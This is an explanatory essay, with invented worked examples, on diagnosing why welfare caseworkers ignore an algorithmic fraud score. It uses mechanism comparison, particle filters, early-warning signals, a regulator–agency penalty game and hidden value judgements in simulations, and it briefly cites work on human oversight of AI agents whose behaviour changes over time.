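This example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. An office at the welfare agency used to investigate 90% of the claims flagged by the fraud score and now investigates 60%. The value at stake is that the agency should investigate fraud and leave honest people alone. The modeller measures failures each month by adding the number of honest claimants investigated to the number of correct flags ignored. In the relevant part of the pipeline, the score flags a claim and a caseworker either investigates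 it or ignores the flag.

The office gets 200 flags a month. Half are easy cases that take an hour to investigate, and half are hard cases that take four. The modeller considers three mechanisms:

- **Lost trust.** The score is right 80% of the time, but after some false alarms caseworkers ignore 40% of flags without opening the file.
- **Excess workload.** The score is right 80% of the time, but caseworkers have only 180 hours a month. They investigate all the easy cases and have time for 20 hard ones.
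- **Justified correction.** The score has deteriorated and is right only half the time. Caseworkers look at every file and drop the flags they can see are wrong, which are all 50 of the wrong easy flags and 30 of the 50 wrong hard ones.

Each mechanism makes the office ignore 80 flags a month, but they leave different traces:

| | Lost trust | Excess workload | Justified correction |
|---|---|---|---|
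| Easy flags ignored | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Hard flags ignored | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Flags ignored with 160 in the queue | 40% | 34% | 40% |
| Flags ignored with 240 in the queue | 40% | 44% | 40% |
| Correct flags ignored | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Wrong flags ignored | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Followed flags that prove correct | 80% | 80% | 83% |

An agency is most likely to have the figure in the last row, which barely differs between the mechanisms. The two rows above it would immediately reveal justified correction, but the agency cannot fill them in because nobody investigates the flags that staff ignore.

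The diagnosis matters because the obvious remedy, ordering staff to follow every flag, can help or harm. If staff have lost trust, the order reduces failures from 88 a month to 40. If they are correcting errors, it raises failures from 20 a month to 100, all of them investigations of honest people. If they are overworked, they cannot follow the order.

### Choosing what to find out next

Suppose the records show that staff ignore 20% of easy flags and 60% of hard ones. No single mechanism predicts this, but two mixtures of mechanisms do. In the first, half the flags go to caseworkers who have lost trust and half to overworked ones. In the second, 60% go to overworked caseworkers and 40% to caseworkers who handle a new benefit and are correcting the score's frequent errors on it. Queue length hardly helps to distinguish the mixtures, because it affects the share of flags ignored almost identically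 in both.

The agency could distinguish the two mixtures better by investigating a random sample of the ignored flags than by running a trial in which each caseworker gets half as many flags. Out of 50 sampled flags, about 40 should prove correct under the mixture of lost trust and overwork, and about 24 under the mixture of overwork and correction. In the trial, staff would ignore 29% of flags under the first mixture and 27% under the second, which is too small a gap to be useful.

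Such a sample would expose between 10 and 26 honest claimants to an investigation that a caseworker had decided against. The agency could limit the harm by checking records first and contacting claimants only if something looks wrong.

A poor fit can sometimes show that a mechanism is missing from the list. For example, Osoba and colleagues do not include workload among the causes they suggest for overrides. A modeller who considered only lost trust and correction would find that no mixture of the two fits these records, because under either one staff would ignore at least 40% of easy flags.

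### Situational awareness of a running system

Diagnosis after the fact uses a finished set of records, but an agency that wants to act sooner has to repeat the comparison as records arrive. It then needs all three levels of situational awareness. For perception, it needs regular samples of ignored flags as well as the usual monthly figures. For comprehension, it needs an up-to-date estimate of which mechanisms are at work. For projection, it runs the simulated offices forward to see what would happen if it hired staff or replaced the score.

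Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that the theory of shared situational awareness assumes behaviour is fairly stable, so that people who compare what they expected with what happened come to understand each other better. That assumption suits a fixed fraud score, but an AI agent's behaviour may change after a model update, a new system prompt, wider access to tools, or an addition to its memory. A manager who understood the agent well in March could misjudge it in April, even though she has made no mistake and her staff have changed nothing.

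Lou and colleagues argue that repeated updating may amplify a misunderstanding, and that people may lose real oversight of an agent even while they share an understanding with it. Their paper is a conceptual commentary and does not test these claims. Still, if an agency that keeps dated versions of its scoring rule used an AI agent, it would also have to keep dated versions of the agent's instructions and permissions.

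### Data assimilation with a particle filter

Weather forecasters continually correct their models with new measurements, which is called data assimilation. *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter* (Malleson, Minors and colleagues, 2019) partly credits this practice for seven-day forecasts becoming more accurate than five-day forecasts were in the 1990s. Agent-based modellers typically calibrate once on old data and then let the model run, so the simulation diverges from the real system.

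A particle filter is one way to correct such a model. Each particle is a complete simulated office. The filter runs all of them forward until the next record arrives, then weights each one by how likely it was to produce that record. It then draws a new set of offices in proportion to the weights, so good matches appear several times and poor ones disappear.

Suppose the modeller starts with 1,000 simulated offices. In 500 of them, staff have lost trust and ignore each hard flag with probability 40%. In the other 500, they are overworked and ignore it with probability 80%. Ten hard flags arrive each week, and in the first week the real staff ignore seven. The probability of this is 4.2% in an office that has lost trust and 20.1% in an overworked one. The new weight on overwork is

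(0.5 × 0.201) / (0.5 × 0.201 + 0.5 × 0.042) = 0.83

About 830 of the next 1,000 offices will therefore be overworked ones. The next two weeks might go like this:

| Week | Hard flags ignored, out of 10 | Probability if trust is lost | Probability if overworked | Weight on overwork afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4.2% | 20.1% | 83% |
| 2 | 5 | 20.1% | 2.6% | 38% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.1% | 30.2% | 95% |

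If a manager had hired extra staff after the first week, the next week's evidence would have counted against that decision, and later evidence would have supported it again. In a full filter, the offices would also differ in their backlogs and in each caseworker's trust, both of which would change from week to week.

The weights always add up to 100%, even if every hypothesis is wrong. Suppose staff are correcting errors, and in the first week they ignore three hard flags out of ten, as that mechanism predicts. The filter would put 99.6% of the weight on lost trust. Nothing would look wrong, because three in ten would also be unremarkable for an office that has lost trust.

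Malleson and colleagues tested a particle filter on a simple model of passengers crossing a station concourse. Passengers walk at different speeds, and a fast one who catches up with a slow one passes on the left or right at random. The researchers used one run of the model as the "real" station, so they knew its true state and could measure the filter's error.

Ten particles were enough for ten passengers, but the filter needed about 10,000 for 30 to 40 passengers, and the researchers expect that hundreds or thousands of passengers would require millions. As with approximate Bayesian computation, each additional unknown makes a random guess less likely to get everything right.

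A particle filter with too few particles can end up with copies of a single simulated office, none of them close to the real one. Malleson and colleagues countered this by adding random noise to the particles, but too much noise increased the error. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) applies a particle filter to countries' responses to COVID-19. It also describes a crowd simulation in which a filter discarded versions of the model that would later have predicted well.

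The station test was also easier than a real application. The filter was given each passenger's entry time, top speed and destination, and regular updates on everyone's approximate position. Malleson and colleagues consider such tracking unrealistic and not worth the loss of privacy. They suggest using anonymous counts instead, but do not know whether counts would be enough to identify the right model. The agency would have the same problem if it protected its staff by recording overrides only by office. The modeller could not then tell one caseworker who ignores everything from five who each ignore a little.

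The 2023 study calls agent-based models with data assimilation "extremely rare". *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (Tipuric, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is still no general way of combining the two.

### Early-warning signals

A monitor might also detect that a tipping point is near without knowing which mechanism is responsible. The idea comes mostly from ecology and climate science. As many systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* gives the standard formulas for a system that fluctuates around a steady state:

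autocorrelation after time τ = e^(λτ)

variance = −σ² / (2λ)

The number λ is negative and describes how fast disturbances die away, and σ is the size of the random shocks. Autocorrelation measures how closely the system's state resembles its state a time τ earlier. According to the 2025 paper, as λ approaches zero, disturbances last longer and accumulate, so autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit.

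Suppose a bad week lowers the share of flags an office follows by 10 percentage points. If λ is −1 per week, 3.7 points of the drop remain a week later, and the weekly autocorrelation is 0.37. If λ is −0.1 per week, 9 points remain, the autocorrelation is 0.90, and the variance is ten times as large.

The earlier caseworker model behaves similarly. In an office of five with one shared opinion, the standard deviation of that opinion is about 3 percentage points when 90% of flags are correct, and more than 15 points when 82% are correct, just above the tipping point of 80%. A manager who looked only at the average might not notice the danger until the office had stopped using the score.

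The signals raise false alarms. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a system with no tipping point if the random shocks themselves change. At the agency, a fall in the number of flags would raise the variance even if nobody's behaviour changed. If an office follows 80% of flags, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 4 points with 100 flags a week and 8 points with 25, which quadruples the variance.

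Studies of past collapses can make early warning signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) examines simulated systems that collapsed by chance, without approaching a tipping point. Many still showed rising variance or autocorrelation, because the measurement window included part of the run of chance disturbances that ended in collapse. A researcher who studied only collapsed systems would count these increases as successful warnings.

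The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common the danger is. Suppose 5 of 100 offices are near a tipping point, and the signal appears in 4 of those 5 and in 19 of the other 95. Then only 4 of the 23 alarms (17%) are real, even though the signal detects 80% of the offices in danger.

The signals also miss transitions. *Tipping Point Forecasting in Non-Stationary Dynamics on Function Spaces* (2023) applied them to a five-variable model of cloud cover. Autocorrelation did not trend upward for any variable, and variance did for only one. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, the warning can come much later than simple models suggest, or not appear at all if the monitor tracks the wrong quantity. For example, an agency that watched total payments might see no change while its caseworkers stopped relying on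 the score.

Even a genuine signal may be of little use to the people who receive it. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the collapse of honey bee colonies. An agency also has short records. A year of weekly figures gives 52 points, and a quarter-year window contains 13. An autocorrelation estimated from 13 points has a standard error of roughly 0.28, so the agency could not reliably distinguish 0.4 from 0.7. A new target from head office could also change behaviour overnight, with no slowing down beforehand.

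These signals are therefore better suited to choosing where to investigate than to choosing a response. For example, if variance rises in one office, investigators could sample that office's ignored flags first.

### The regulatory game

Besides an agency that monitors itself, Osoba and colleagues propose modelling an outside regulator as a player in a game. The regulated organisations pursue their own goals, while the regulator observes outcomes within its mandate, such as fairness, and imposes penalties or rewards. The regulator could use reinforcement learning or control theory to work out which penalties lead to the outcomes it wants. Osoba and colleagues limit the proposal to regulators who care more about measurable results than about procedures. They illustrate the game with a diagram but do not work it through.

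A small invented version shows how it might work, and how it might fail. The evidence against each flagged claimant implies some probability x of fraud, and the claimants are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The agency recovers $1,000 from each correct accusation, and the regulator charges it a penalty F for each wrongful one. The agency accuses a claimant if

1,000x > F(1 − x)

With no penalty, the agency accuses everyone, and half the accusations are wrong. With a penalty of $1,000, it accuses only people with x above 0.5, and 25% of the accusations are wrong. If the regulator wants at most 10% to be wrong, it can keep raising the penalty to $4,000, when the agency accuses only people with x above 0.8.

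Suppose the regulator learns of wrongful accusations only through successful appeals, and the agency makes appealing so tedious that half of the wrongly accused give up. The agency then expects to pay only $2,000 per wrongful accusation and lowers its threshold to 0.67. About 17% of accusations are wrong, but the regulator sees 8%. Because this is below its target, the regulator reduces the penalty, settling at $3,000, where it sees 10% but the true figure is 20%. The regulator's learning method works as designed, but it relies on a measure that the agency has learned to influence. The regulator could avoid this by investigating a random sample of accusations itself.

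This is one form of the general objection that regulated parties adapt to whatever model a regulator uses. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) describes a firm that faces strict rules for "high-risk" AI systems and splits its decision into components that each fall below the threshold. Auditors check the components one by one, but the discrimination arises from their combination. Suppose an audit accepts any step that a minority passes at 80% or more of the majority's rate. Three successive steps at 85% would each be accepted, but the minority would pass all three at only 61% of the majority's rate.

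Paz says this pattern recurs whenever simple rules are applied to adaptive systems, but the scenario is an illustration and the paper offers no data on how often the pattern occurs. Paz recommends simulating firms' possible responses to a rule before it takes effect, and treating the rule as provisional afterwards. The simulation would help only if the modeller let the simulated firms split their systems. A regulator could invite people to look for such loopholes in the model, much as companies pay outsiders to find security flaws.

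### Hidden value judgements and responsibility

Another objection is that a simulation can make a political choice look technical. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues show in *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making* how this happens when a modeller turns a value into something measurable. In their water policy example, "social justice" becomes "equal opportunities", which is measured partly by the share of households using less than 100 litres per person a day. A household may use so little because it cannot afford more, or because it wants to save water. A policy that discouraged voluntary saving would lower this share, which would count as an improvement, without helping poor households.

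The welfare office makes a similar implicit choice when it counts investigating an honest person and missing a fraud as equally bad. Under that measure, the order to follow every flag reduces failures from 88 to 40 in an office that has lost trust. If investigating an honest person counted five times as much, the same order would raise the weighted total from 184 to 200, so the advice would reverse even though the records and the diagnosis were the same.

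Perello-Moragues and colleagues argue that stating the values in the model makes such choices easier to contest. An official who decides by instinct also weighs these harms against each other, but nobody can inspect the weights. Even with a model, people outside the modelling team can challenge the choices only if they can find and understand them. The researchers suggest asking whether the model accounts for everyone affected, whether it can be audited, and whether its results could withstand a public hearing.

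They also warn that officials may come to treat a model as a black box and, in the worst case, hand over their responsibility to it. They distinguish between using a model to understand a problem, to predict, and to persuade. An official who only wants support for a decision she has already made has little reason to mention the model's limits. One safeguard is to have officials record their own judgement and reasons before they see the simulation's forecast, as Allegheny County's call screeners did with the risk score. A later comparison could show whether the official ever disagreed with the model. The agency should also name the person responsible for the decision.

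### Use in practice

Tipuric and colleagues examine the "digital twin", a virtual copy of a system that exchanges data with the original and is the closest thing governments have to a live model of this kind. They cite a 2025 review which found that digital twins remain largely absent from policymaking and administrative work. One reason is that a rocket engine's basic design stays fixed, whereas a city's population changes its habits, politics and membership, so a model of it needs constant revalidation. Policy also takes months or years to change, which reduces the benefit of hourly data.

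Their own example is a demonstrator built over 16 months with Newcastle City Council in England. It simulates the energy use of individual homes and their occupants, and lets officials see the effect of switching selected homes to heat pumps. Across neighbourhoods in five English cities, its estimates correlated with official figures at 0.90 to 0.97, although the city totals were 10–18% too low. This comparison is a good test of whether the model can identify areas of high energy use, but it doesn't test how residents would respond to a policy, because the user decides which homes get a heat pump.

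The demonstrator helps officials plan but does not monitor how staff use an algorithm. The station and COVID-19 models were research experiments. None of these projects involves an agency running an agent-based model of its own staff and algorithm day to day, though such a project could exist without a published account.

Audits of how an organisation and its AI systems work together also remain uncommon in 2026. This limits the models as well as the oversight of AI, because the modeller has little evidence about which failures are common. In the particle filter, she guessed a starting weight of 50% each for lost trust and overwork. With the results of a hundred audits of similar offices, she could have based those weights on how often each had been the cause, and she might have learned to include justified correction as another possible cause.
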